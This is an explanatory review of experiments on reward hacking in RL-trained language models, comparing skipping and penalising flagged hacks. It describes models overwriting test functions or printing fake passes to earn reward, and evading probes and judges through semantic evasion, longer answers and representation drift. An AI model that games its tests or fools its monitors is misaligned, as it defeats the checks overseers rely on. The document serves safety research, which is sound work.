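Suppose a classifier catches every rigged test that contains a bare `return` and misses every one that prints "All tests passed". At first, nine in ten hacks use `return`, so the classifier has 90% recall. The printing version always earns a reward of 3.5, however large the penalty on the `return` version. A larger penalty therefore can't remove the incentive to hack, though it could if the classifier missed the same share of hacks at random.

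Skipping doesn't solve the problem either, because the flagged version has an advantage of zero while the printing version gets the full R − K. At the start, the total push towards hacking is the same as with random errors, since one hack in ten goes undetected either way. The classifier still catches 90% of hacks as they spread if its errors are random, but with the systematic error, the policy shifts to the printing version and recall falls towards zero. Ward and colleagues built classifiers with blind spots of this kind and report that neither filtering nor a penalty prevented hacking.

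Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in reward checkers. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that graded perfectly except for the errors they inserted. Accepting a wrong answer is similar to missing a violation, because training reinforces an answer it shouldn't. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted every answer containing "Certainly", performance levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With "python" as the trigger, performance fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output.

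The damage depended largely on how often a trigger appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rare triggers that tended to appear in bad answers usually faded away, which suggests that some of the classifier's blind spots are harmless because the policy never learns to use them. However, a low starting rate didn't prevent hacking on the coding task, where *Steering RL Training* found that Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of answers before training.

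The initial error rate can also be misleading. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then restricted it to accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The restricted checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse final performance, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. A skip classifier's recall before training could be similarly misleading if training makes the violations it misses common.

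Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm than missing violations. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic.

### The reward for going unflagged

A policy gains when the classifier misses a hack under both methods, but it usually gains more under a penalty. Skipping treats a flagged hack as if its reward were K, so the policy gains R − K when the hack is missed. A penalty lowers a flagged hack's reward to R − P, so the policy gains P when the hack is missed. In the earlier group, the gain is 2.5 under skipping and 3.0 or 4.0 under the two penalties.

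The difference grows as the policy improves. If the kept answers average 3.0, the policy gains only 0.5 from evasion under skipping, but its gain under a fixed penalty stays the same. A weak classifier widens the difference further, because deterring hacking then requires a larger penalty, which increases the reward for evasion. Skipping avoids this increase, but it never eliminates the net gain from hacking.

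### Moving the threshold

The next table applies the formulas to the coding probe described earlier, using the recall and false-positive rates that Wong and colleagues measured. The last column gives the smallest penalty that would make a hack worth less than an honest attempt that always fails.

| Threshold | Hacks per correct answer before hacks gain more under skipping | Hack share at that point if 2% are correct | Break-even penalty |
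|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 2.3% | 24.6 |
| 0.48 | 1.8 | 3.7% | 7.2 |
| 0.29 | 5.0 | 10% | 6.2 |

At the strictest threshold, skipping gives correct answers almost no advantage over hacks. The loosest threshold gives them a much larger advantage, because it discards about 40% of correct answers but an even higher share of hacks.

Loosening the threshold helps less with a penalty. Lowering it from 0.48 to 0.29 raises recall by 37 percentage points but also raises the false-positive rate by 30 points, so the break-even penalty barely changes. A penalty of 6.2 at the loosest threshold would also give about 40% of correct answers a reward of −2.7. Correct answers would still earn more on average than wrong ones, but the signal from each answer would be much less reliable.

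The table treats the probe's errors as random, which is optimistic. If they are systematic, lowering the threshold catches some kinds of hack that the probe used to miss, but the policy can still find the others. Lowering it helps most when those remaining hacks are rare or hard to write. Skipping gives the policy less guidance on how to evade the classifier than a penalty that grows with the score, which would reward every small reduction, even among answers that stay above the threshold. But with a hard threshold of 0.48, a hack that scores 0.47 still gets its full reward, while one that scores 0.49 is skipped.

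### Limits on rewards that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether a better proxy reward could rule out hacking altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank a pair of cleaning plans in opposite orders. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

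The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model can mix behaviours in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such mixture is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, useful exceptions always exist, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition to this one. Gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the finite case offers little reassurance.

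A penalty creates another reward function, so the theorem applies to it directly. It doesn't apply directly to skipping, because a flagged answer is then worth K, which changes with the policy. But it does apply to a smaller task in which the policy can write only unflagged answers, where K is the ordinary average reward. If the classifier always misses one kind of hack, a policy that writes only that hack gets a K of 3.5 without solving anything, while an honest policy with a 90% success rate gets 3.2.

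Even with perfect labels, the coding reward is hackable by this definition. A policy whose code always compiles but never works earns an average proxy reward of 0.5, while one that solves one problem in ten but otherwise writes code that doesn't compile earns 0.35. Few people would describe the first policy's behaviour as hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

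*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The coding reward correlates closely with real success at the start of training, when hacks are rare. But under skipping with imperfect recall, a policy that always hacks is among those that maximise K, and it solves fewer problems than the untrained model.

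Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. Skipping doesn't restrict the policies, but it slows optimisation towards hacking. That may be enough if the run ends early or if correct answers become common before hacks do.

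## Experiments with perfect labels and with random labelling errors

Only two studies have tested skipping with perfect labels. In *Steering RL Training*, three runs of 200 steps finished with almost no hacking. Wong and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with ten runs of 400 steps, and hacking broke out in four of them. These results are consistent with skipping mainly slowing hacking down, since a longer run gives hacks more time to spread.

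### The test-overwriting environment

Both studies train Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the LeetCode task, in batches of 16 problems with 16 answers each, or 256 answers in total. The researchers chose medium and hard problems and dropped any that the model solved in all 16 attempts before training. That left 992 training problems, the hardest of the three sets compared earlier. They switched off the model's written reasoning and capped answers at 1,536 tokens.

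The researchers score an answer by checking whether it defines `run_tests()`, whether it passes that version, and whether it passes the real tests. These checks give five categories. The rewards in the table assume that the code compiles.

| Category | Replaces the tests | Passes its own tests | Passes the real tests | Reward | Perfect label flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | – | Yes | 3.5 | No |
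| Incorrect | No | – | No | 0.5 | No |
| Hack | Yes | Yes | No | 3.5 | Yes |
| Correct with overwrite | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 | No |
| Failed attempt | Yes | No | – | 0.5 | No |

A run counts as hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. In 2026 the researchers also counted runs that collapsed into useless answers, with fewer than about 6% correct.

After training, they measure hacking on unseen problems with the loophole open, and coding performance on the same problems with it closed. For the hacking test, they give the evaluation function a different name, such as `verify_answer`, so a model that had only memorised `run_tests()` would not be counted as hacking.

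In the 2025 runs without any protection, the model discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. Afterwards, about 79% of its test answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. In some of these runs, hacks later took the place of these correct answers, so the model was losing its ability to solve the problems. For a baseline model trained on the same problems without the loophole, the hacking rate stayed close to zero.

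Confusion about what `run_tests()` is for might explain part of this behaviour. When the researchers used a prompt explaining that the function checks the solution and raises an error if a test fails, the hacking rate fell to about 21%. They ran this version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the model learned to hack even with the explanation.

The 2026 study uses the same model, training problems and batch size as the 2025 study, but runs each experiment with ten seeds instead of three. A seed fixes the order of the training data and other random choices. Training lasts 400 steps and goes through the training problems about six and a half times, twice as often as in the 2025 study. The 2026 study also tests the trained models on 238 problems instead of 113.

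### Skipping with perfect labels

The researchers get perfect labels by running the real tests on every answer, so the trainer can drop every hack and nothing else. In 2025, models trained this way hacked on 0.9% of test answers, compared with about 0% for models trained with a penalty. The test used 113 problems, with ten answers per problem in each of three runs, so 0.9% is about 30 of 3,390 answers.

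The researchers called both methods successful, but they noticed that hacking was rising slowly in the skipping runs. Attempts to replace the tests also increased, even though the trainer removed every successful hack. The penalty runs showed little or no such rise.

The 2026 runs make the slow rise look more serious. Skipping with perfect labels still helped, as four of the ten runs ended in hacking, compared with all ten unprotected runs on the same problems. If skipping had no effect, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

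The two results conflict less than they seem to. If each run had a 40% chance of ending in hacking, three runs would all avoid it 22% of the time, so the 2025 result could be luck. The extra 200 steps may also have mattered, because they gave the slow rise time to continue. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations. Wong and colleagues extended unprotected runs on their easiest problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw almost no change, but they had no budget to extend the others.

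### Why hacking grows when every hack is dropped

In both studies, the researchers blame correlated behaviour, meaning the failed attempts and correct answers with overwrites that their labels leave in the update. These two categories made up most of the kept answers in the 2026 run they plot as an example. They add that without a penalty, the model never learns that hacking is the bad behaviour.

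A small calculation, which comes from neither study, shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 20 of 100 answers and replaces the tests in a quarter of its answers, whether or not the code works. It then replaces the tests in 5 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The 20 wrong ones are hacks, since replacing the tests doesn't make the code work.

After the trainer drops the 20 hacks, the only remaining answers with an overwrite are the five correct ones, while all the honest failures remain. Overwriting therefore correlates with success among the kept answers, and training strengthens it. The table shows the sum of the advantages, before division by the standard deviation, for the answers with an overwrite that are included in the update. A positive sum makes overwriting more likely.

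| Treatment | Average reward used as baseline | Total advantage of answers with an overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.70 | +45 |
| Skip the hacks | 1.25 | +11.25 |
| Penalise the hacks by 3.0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Skip every answer with an overwrite | 1.10 | 0 |

Skipping only the hacks leaves a quarter of the original reinforcement for overwriting the tests, because the policy is still rewarded when it overwrites them and also answers correctly. A policy that learns to overwrite the tests on problems it can solve will probably also do so on problems it can't, where the result is a hack.

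The penalty removes the incentive to hack by giving a hack the same reward as an honest failure. That fits the 2025 result, in which the penalised models hacked no more than the untrained one. In this example the penalty only removes the reward for overwriting and doesn't teach the policy to avoid it, so the researchers' point about bad behaviour is slightly too strong.

Skipping every answer with an overwrite works equally well here, but it also skips five of the 20 correct answers. Wong and colleagues similarly recommend pairing skipping with a classifier that flags broadly enough to catch most attempts. A run with perfect labels for every overwrite, successful or not, would be the direct test, but neither study describes one.

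If this account is right, the four failed runs are as much a test of how a violation was defined as of skipping, because even labels that identify hacks perfectly can leave the main ingredient of a hack in the training data.

### Better code than the clean baseline

In 2025 the models trained with perfect labels also wrote better code than the clean baseline, under both skipping and a penalty. This surprised the researchers, because the clean baseline had no loophole to exploit and so should not have lost any training to hacking. They suggest that it may still have learned behaviour resembling attempted hacking, such as writing its own test function for no benefit. They also wonder whether hacking is linked to poor reasoning in general, in which case suppressing hacking would also improve reasoning.

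The gain may not be real. The researchers report it as significant at the 1% level, but their test compares average scores problem by problem across the 113 test problems. It can show that these three trained models beat the three baseline models on similar problems. It is much weaker evidence that another training run would beat the baseline, because that depends on variation between runs, and there were only three runs of each kind.

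Later claims are more modest. The abstract of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, apparently an intermediate write-up of the project, describes the best interventions as comparable to training without the loophole. Near the end of the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues write that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. The safer reading is that perfect labels let the model learn the task about as well as it would without the loophole.

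### Labels flipped at random

To simulate a worse classifier, the researchers start with the perfect labels and flip some at random. At 90% accuracy, the classifier misses one hack in ten and wrongly flags one non-hacking answer in ten. At 70%, both error rates are 30%. At 50%, the flags carry no information about hacking.

The next table lists the methods each study used. The last two columns use the formulas from the previous section to show how much more a hack earns than an honest failure under a penalty of 3.0, and how far hacks must outnumber correct answers before they gain more under skipping.

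| Label accuracy | 2025, three runs per method | 2026, ten runs per method | Extra reward for a hack under the penalty | Hacks per correct answer before hacks gain more under skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Skipping and penalty | Skipping and penalty | 0 | No limit |
| 90% | Skipping and penalty | Penalty | 0.6 | 9 |
| 70% | Skipping and penalty | Penalty | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | – | Penalty | 3.0 | 1 |

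The 2026 appendices report skipping with simulated labels only when those labels are perfect, so the evidence on skipping with random labelling errors consists of six 200-step runs from 2025.

*Steering RL Training* concludes that a penalty reduced hacking more than skipping did at 90% and 70% accuracy, but the counts are small. Across all five classifiers in the study, including the trained ones, four of 15 skipping runs and one of 15 penalty runs ended with more than 20% hacking. A difference of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time.

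Skipping failed in four runs. At most three of them involved trained classifiers, and none used perfect labels, because the perfect-label runs averaged too little hacking to include a failure. At least one failure must therefore have come from the six runs with randomly flipped labels. The penalty's only failure also came from a run with flipped labels, so each method may have failed only once under random labelling errors.

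At equal classifier accuracy, however, models trained with skipping solved about 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than those trained with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This estimate again pools all the classifiers. The researchers attribute the difference to penalties on innocent answers, which discourage the good code in them. A classifier with 70% accuracy penalises three in ten innocent answers.

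In 2026, Wong and colleagues used randomly flipped labels to study how much a classifier's accuracy matters. Penalties based on labels that were 90% or 70% accurate suppressed hacking at least as well as penalties based on a real probe or judge of the same or higher accuracy. The models also learned the task at least as well. The researchers attribute this to the errors being random, which leaves the policy no pattern to exploit.

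This suggests that skipping works better in the flipped-label runs than it would with a trained classifier of the same accuracy. Outside an experiment, a trained classifier is the only option.

### The penalty run that failed

One of the three penalty runs with 90% accurate labels ended in hacking. Hacking averaged 15% across the three, so the failed run must have reached about 45% if the other two stayed near zero. The classifier's accuracy stayed high throughout that run.

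In this run, described earlier, a few missed hacks around step 50 started the rise in hacking. Once hacks were common, chance no longer mattered much, because their average reward stayed above that of a wrong answer.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain how a few answers could start this. If all 16 answers to a hard problem fail the real tests, there are no false alarms, and the classifier misses one hack, that answer gets a reward of 3.5 while the other 15 get 0.5, including any hacks that were caught. The missed hack then has a normalised advantage of about +3.9, and each of the others has −0.26, so the missed hack counts for as much as the other 15 answers combined. If the classifier misses none, all 16 get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. On such problems, the penalty therefore discourages caught hacks only when the classifier misses another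 hack.

Skipping has the same weakness, since a missed hack also gets a reward of 3.5 among answers that get 0.5. The early outcome depends on which hacks happen to be missed, which may be why similar runs ended so differently.

The researchers warn that the larger penalty they propose as a remedy would also do more harm to innocent answers flagged by mistake.

The arithmetic explains the failed run well but predicts worse results at 70% accuracy, where a hack earns 1.8 more than an honest failure instead of 0.6. But none of the three 70% penalty runs ended with more than 20% hacking. Chance or slower learning could account for this. Penalising 30% of innocent answers makes every signal noisier, including the one that favours hacks, so a run of 200 steps may end before hacking becomes common.

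### Fine-tuning on data with every hack removed

Some correct answers also contain overwrites, so a kept sample can include part of a hack. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found something similar when the hack-related part was only in the model's reasoning. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers.

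Each of their coding problems came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to special-case its solution by adding code that returned the wrong value for that one input. The researchers counted any such solution as a hack.

They first generated answers with a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. Under this prompt, 28% of answers were hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, used a language-model judge to remove the remaining hacks, and then checked the data by hand, catching two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt.

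After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, although its training data contained no hacks. It hacked nearly as often as a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on nothing but hacks. One commenter objected to this comparison because the ordinary fine-tuning kept the prompt that encouraged hacking. A model trained that way can learn to hack only when told to.

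The researchers trace the increase to the reasoning that came before the honest answers. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered writing a workaround for such tests, then wrote the correct function. Training on this passage without the system prompt teaches the model to think about workarounds that nobody asked for.

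Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a closely related model even when the text doesn't seem to express it. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same 146 answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

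Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded answer, so rewarding a correct answer reached through thoughts about hacking reinforces those thoughts. One reply pointed out that this conflates two claims. Training on a passage of reasoning clearly makes similar passages more likely, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that produced the passage, since a different computation might produce the same words. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning but doesn't test the one about internal computation.

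Several commenters asked for a version trained on the final code alone, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. If the increase disappeared in that version, the written reasoning would be the cause. Another commenter suggested that the filter might have favoured problems where hacking was unnatural, so that even talking about it showed an unusual inclination to hack. Azarbal answered that sampling ten answers per problem had often produced an honest one even where hacks were common. She also said that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge to identify the hacks.

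### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

The condition in which hacking rose differs from skipping because the researchers changed the prompt between generating the answers and training on them. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same prompt for both. Hacking fell in their control condition, which kept the prompt and is therefore a closer match to skipping. Azarbal and colleagues say that removing a prompt is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

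The control doesn't show that skipping works either. Fine-tuning on accepted answers corresponds to using a baseline of zero, which pushes directly against the rejected hacks. Wong and colleagues' runs use the average reward of the kept samples as the baseline, which lacks this effect. Fine-tuning on filtered data can therefore reduce hacking in a setting where skipping during reinforcement learning would not.

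In reinforcement learning, a slight increase in the inclination to hack can also build up, because the next batch then contains more hack-related material. A single round of fine-tuning on 146 answers can't show this build-up. But reinforcement learning can also counteract the increase. It gives wrong answers a negative advantage, so it discourages thoughts about hacking whenever they lead to an honest failure, whereas fine-tuning on honest answers reinforces those thoughts every time.

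Kept samples might teach hacking on the LeetCode task too, even if the filter makes no mistakes. Written reasoning can't explain the failures there, because the researchers had switched it off. The overwritten test function may have had the same effect, since it appears in both correct answers and hacks and a label based on the outcome ignores it. A model that reasons before answering could learn to hack from both its reasoning and the overwritten function.

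As a more direct test, one commenter proposed taking the model with the raised hacking rate and training it further with ordinary reinforcement learning, filtering out every hack. The earlier derivation predicts that hacking would fall if the baseline were zero and rewards were positive, but with the kept average as the baseline, it would fall only if the model got better at solving the problems honestly.

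## Experiments with trained probes and language-model judges

The 2025 and 2026 studies also tested skipping with trained probes and language-model judges on the test-overwriting task. In *Steering RL Training*, three of six skipping runs ended in hacking, compared with none of six runs that used the same classifiers to apply a penalty. Yet Wong and colleagues recommend skipping rather than penalties when using probes, mainly because of how training affects the probe rather than how often the model hacks.

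### How a probe or a judge flags an answer

A probe scores an answer by converting the language model's activations at one layer into a number between 0 and 1. The 2025 probe was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and maps it to that range. The researchers trained it on the hack they wanted to catch and two related ones, using answers from models that had already learned to hack. They varied the name of the test function so that the probe wouldn't just detect the name `run_tests`. On held-out answers its AUC was 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking answer 99% of the time.

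Wong and colleagues trained the main probe in their 2026 study on general examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance, with no examples of the hack itself. This is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know what a model will learn to exploit. The probe's AUC on coding answers was only 0.84. It gives some tokens more weight than others, because simpler probes had become easy to evade as answers grew longer. It reads the activations of the model being trained rather than a frozen copy.

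The researchers set a threshold by scoring a collection of innocent examples and picking the value that a chosen share of them, usually 5%, exceed. They have less control over that share with a judge, because it typically gives whole-number scores. The main 2026 judge, Qwen3 235B, rated answers from 0 to 10. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 3.5% of innocent answers and 67% of hacks. The 2025 judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered only yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust.

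The judges' prompts also differed. The 2025 prompt listed specific ways of tampering with tests, including overwriting the test function. The 2026 prompt described reward hacking in general and didn't mention the loophole. Both included an instruction not to trust an answer's own account of what it was doing.

### The 2025 runs

One of three skipping runs with the probe and two of three with the judge ended in hacking, compared with none of the six penalty runs. A difference this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so these runs on their own only weakly favour the penalty. The pooled totals given earlier, which include the runs with simulated labels, also favour it.

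Skipping reduced coding performance less than penalties did. The 2.3-point advantage mentioned earlier is adjusted for each run's classifier accuracy, which averaged 75%. Performance correlated strongly with that accuracy under both methods (0.83 for skipping and 0.75 for penalties). The researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy and hacking rates.

The probe penalty worked well. Each run produced about 51,200 answers, with at most three hacks and ten failed or unnecessary attempts. At the untrained model's rate of 0.09%, that many answers would include about 46 hacks and attempts. Yet the probe was only 80% accurate during training, worse than the simulated 90% classifier whose penalty failed in one run. The researchers suggest that the probe may have flagged precursors of hacking as well as hacks. If so, some of its errors would have helped to prevent hacking.

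The judge was much less accurate, at 67% for identifying hacks on held-out data, or 84% if attempts also counted as violations. During training, its accuracy at identifying hacks fell to about 50%. It still caught 85–95% of hacks in the penalty runs, so most of its mistakes must have been false positives. Some of these were probably answers that overwrote the tests without meeting the strict definition of a hack. The earlier analysis of perfect labels suggests that flagging such answers should help, but skipping with the judge still failed twice. Flagging them may not help much if the classifier also flags many ordinary answers.

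### Over-screening

The researchers call one cause of these failures over-screening, in which the classifier flags so many answers that a few missed hacks dominate the update. For example, suppose a batch of 256 answers contains 16 hacks, 40 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and the classifier always catches 12 of the hacks while its false-positive rate varies.

| False-positive rate | Missed hacks | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Total kept | Hacks as a share of high-scoring kept answers |
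|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 38 | 190 | 232 | 10% |
| 50% | 4 | 20 | 100 | 124 | 17% |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 20 | 28 | 50% |
| 95% | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 67% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the training batch contains the four missed hacks and 38 correct answers. At 95%, the missed hacks outnumber the correct answers two to one, even though the classifier catches as many hacks as before. Training on these 16 answers teaches the policy more about hacking than about solving problems. AdamW makes this worse by rescaling the gradient, so a small batch can move the parameters almost as far as a full one.

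The next batch then contains more hacks. The classifier flags most of them, which shrinks the kept batch further even if the false-positive rate stays the same. Correct flags can therefore contribute to over-screening once hacking has started to spread.

The earlier formula for whether hacks or correct answers gain more gives the same result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, hacks gain more than correct answers only if there are at least 3.8 hacks for every correct answer. At 95%, one hack for every five correct answers is enough. Whenever the false-positive rate exceeds recall, skipping gives hacks a relative advantage they wouldn't have without a classifier.

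The probe run that failed in 2025 followed a similar course. The probe's accuracy started high and then fell sharply. The trainer began dropping more than half of all answers, and hacks grew to the vast majority of each update. The researchers looked for a pattern in the answers that would explain the extra flags and found none.

In one of the failed judge runs, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens as the judge began to flag nearly every answer. Hacks eventually made up almost all of the kept answers. The judge was less accurate on long answers, so the researchers suspect that the model had learned to evade it by writing more. But the judge was flagging most of these answers, so writing more was an inefficient way to evade it. The answers may have grown longer for another reason, which then made the judge less accurate.

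In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems where the models could rewrite the test function. In one experiment, they capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps made both models turn to successful hacking sooner. Without a cap, Phi-4-mini never did so on the same problems. The experiment tested the effect of scarce honest rewards and didn't drop any hacks. It still shows that hacking can emerge when correct answers are lost from the update, as they are when skipping removes false positives.

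A penalty avoids this loss because flagged answers stay in the update. If the classifier flags every answer in a group, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally, so a correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. But a hack does too, so in this case the penalty preserves the coding signal without discouraging hacking.

### Skipping compared with two kinds of penalty

In 2026, Wong and colleagues compared three uses of the same classifiers: a thresholded penalty, a graded penalty and skipping. The thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged answer. The graded penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the classifier's score, so most answers lose some reward. For skipping, they set the probe at its 5% threshold and the judge at its 3.5% threshold. The probe misses about half of all hacks at that setting, so those remain in the update from the start.

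The researchers rank the methods by how much information about the classifier reaches the policy, with graded penalties highest and skipping lowest. For penalties, they also calculate the average size of the penalty relative to the other rewards in the first 20 steps, which they call monitor reward dominance. Greater dominance was associated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). Across the pooled probe and judge runs, methods that gave the policy more information ended in hacking or collapse less often, and skipping did worse than either kind of penalty.

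The standard penalty also worked poorly. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the models solved fewer problems than those trained without the loophole. The models trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model.

Very strong penalties caused a different failure. With a graded penalty weighted twice as heavily as the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. At that weight, the average penalty nearly cancelled the reward for solving a problem. The probe missed a few meaningless answers, which then earned more than the ordinary wrong answers it flagged, so training made them more common. Skipping gives such answers no comparable advantage, because the trainer compares them only with other kept answers.

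### Semantic evasion and representation drift

A hack can escape a probe in two ways. Semantic evasion is a shift towards hacks that the probe already missed before training. Wong and colleagues detect it by running the policy's answers through the untrained model and checking how well the probe classifies the resulting activations. Representation drift is a change in the policy's activations that lowers the probe's score for the same text. They measure it as the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the untrained model's.

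For example, if an answer's score falls from 0.60 to 0.36, the drift is −0.24, and a probe with a threshold of 0.48 would no longer flag the answer. In the standard probe-penalty runs, the average drift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12).

Semantic evasion came first in all the probe-penalty runs, and representation drift followed only after hacking had become the main behaviour. Skipping updates on constraint-violating samples prevented the drift completely, but the policy still learned to hack through semantic evasion.

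The earlier analysis of the reward for going unflagged may explain this. Once nearly all the kept answers are hacks, that reward almost disappears under skipping but stays at 3.0 under the standard penalty. The penalty runs therefore drift at a stage when skipping gives the policy almost no reward for drifting.

The amount of classifier signal predicts drift less well than it predicts hacking. Among the probe-penalty runs, the correlation between monitor reward dominance and drift was −0.24, so dominance accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. The absence of drift under skipping supports the researchers' advice much more clearly than this correlation does.

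Drift can also develop when the penalty appears to work. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacked answers from three earlier runs and used it in new training runs. Repeating the three original seeds produced neither hacking breakouts nor drift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the general deception probe.

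In another run, the researchers used the deception probe with a loose threshold as a penalty. The probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, though none was a hack. By the end it flagged almost none, and its average score for the same text had fallen by about 0.2. Its recall on a stored set of hacks had dropped from 89% to 48%. This damage was not visible in the model's answers, so a trainer who checked only for hacking would have missed it.

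### Learned evasion or a changed view of hacking

Wong and colleagues interpret representation drift as learned evasion. A researcher behind the Obfuscation Atlas, a related study of deception probes, disputed this in a comment under the 2025 post. The commenter argued that training on hacks stops the model from representing hacking as deceptive, which lowers a deception probe's score without the policy learning to fool the probe.

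Some drift occurs without a probe in the training loop. The commenter measured a drift of −0.17 on a fixed set of hacks after training without a probe penalty, and −0.25 after training with one. In the commenter's 20-question quiz about overriding evaluation code, the untrained model endorsed the behaviour in 6 answers, the model trained without a probe in 10, and the model trained with the probe penalty in 14.

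The commenter then fine-tuned the original model on hacks written by the models that had evaded the probe. This fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate the text, so it doesn't reward a lower probe score. The drift was still −0.27, and the model endorsed overriding evaluations in 12 of the 20 answers. Those hacks might have contained traces of the earlier evasion, so the commenter also prompted the untrained model to write deceptive-looking hacks and fine-tuned on them. That produced about half as much drift.

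These tests show that drift can occur without pressure from a probe. They don't explain the loose-threshold run, in which the model drifted without any hacks to learn from. They also don't easily explain the seven new-seed runs, in which drift was large even though hacking never took over. In both cases, the penalty itself is the more likely cause.

The skipping runs are harder to interpret. They reinforced many hacks that the probe missed, so the commenter's theory seems to predict drift, but Wong and colleagues found none. The theory could still hold if the probe missed those hacks because the model had never represented them as deceptive, so training had no such representation to change. Both causes probably contribute to drift in ordinary penalty runs.

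The location of the drift doesn't settle whether the model was evading the probe or had genuinely changed its view. Wong and colleagues found that the drift was strongest at layer 22, which the probe monitored, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. They concluded that the eventual evasion is largely local. The commenter replied that the researchers chose layer 22 because it carried the clearest signal of deception, so a genuine change of view would also show up most strongly there. In the commenter's own tests, layer 27 shifted a lot even in models trained without a probe.

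Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to hacking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which studies a different kind of probe, reports that probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training. A simple mathematical mapping between the old and new activations restored their accuracy in all nine cases tested, so the activations still contained the information in a different form. Recalibrating a probe this way might help with representation drift but not with semantic evasion, which exploits errors the probe made from the start.

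Training doesn't always move activations so far. Wu and Tang identified activation directions for concepts such as taking shortcuts. After reinforcement learning, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original (1 means an identical direction), even in models that had learned to hack. This suggests that hacking alone needn't reorganise these concepts. However, they calculated the directions from general sentence pairs, so the model's representation of its own hacked code could still have changed.

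How a trainer uses the probe also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares several ways of training Qwen3.5-9B with a probe on Countdown, a number puzzle. A newly fitted probe differed most from the original when gradients had passed through the probe during training, which gives the optimiser direct information about how to alter the activations. The cosine similarity between the two probes was then 0.53, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the other methods. Wong and colleagues used the probe only to set rewards, which puts weaker pressure on the model, but still found drift under penalties.

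The commenter agrees with their practical advice to check whether a probe still works after training. The cause of the drift matters more for choosing a remedy. If a policy drifts because the penalty rewards lower scores, skipping should help. If it drifts because training reinforces hacks, the trainer has to keep the hacks out of the update, and skipping excludes only the ones the classifier catches.

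### Evasion of judges

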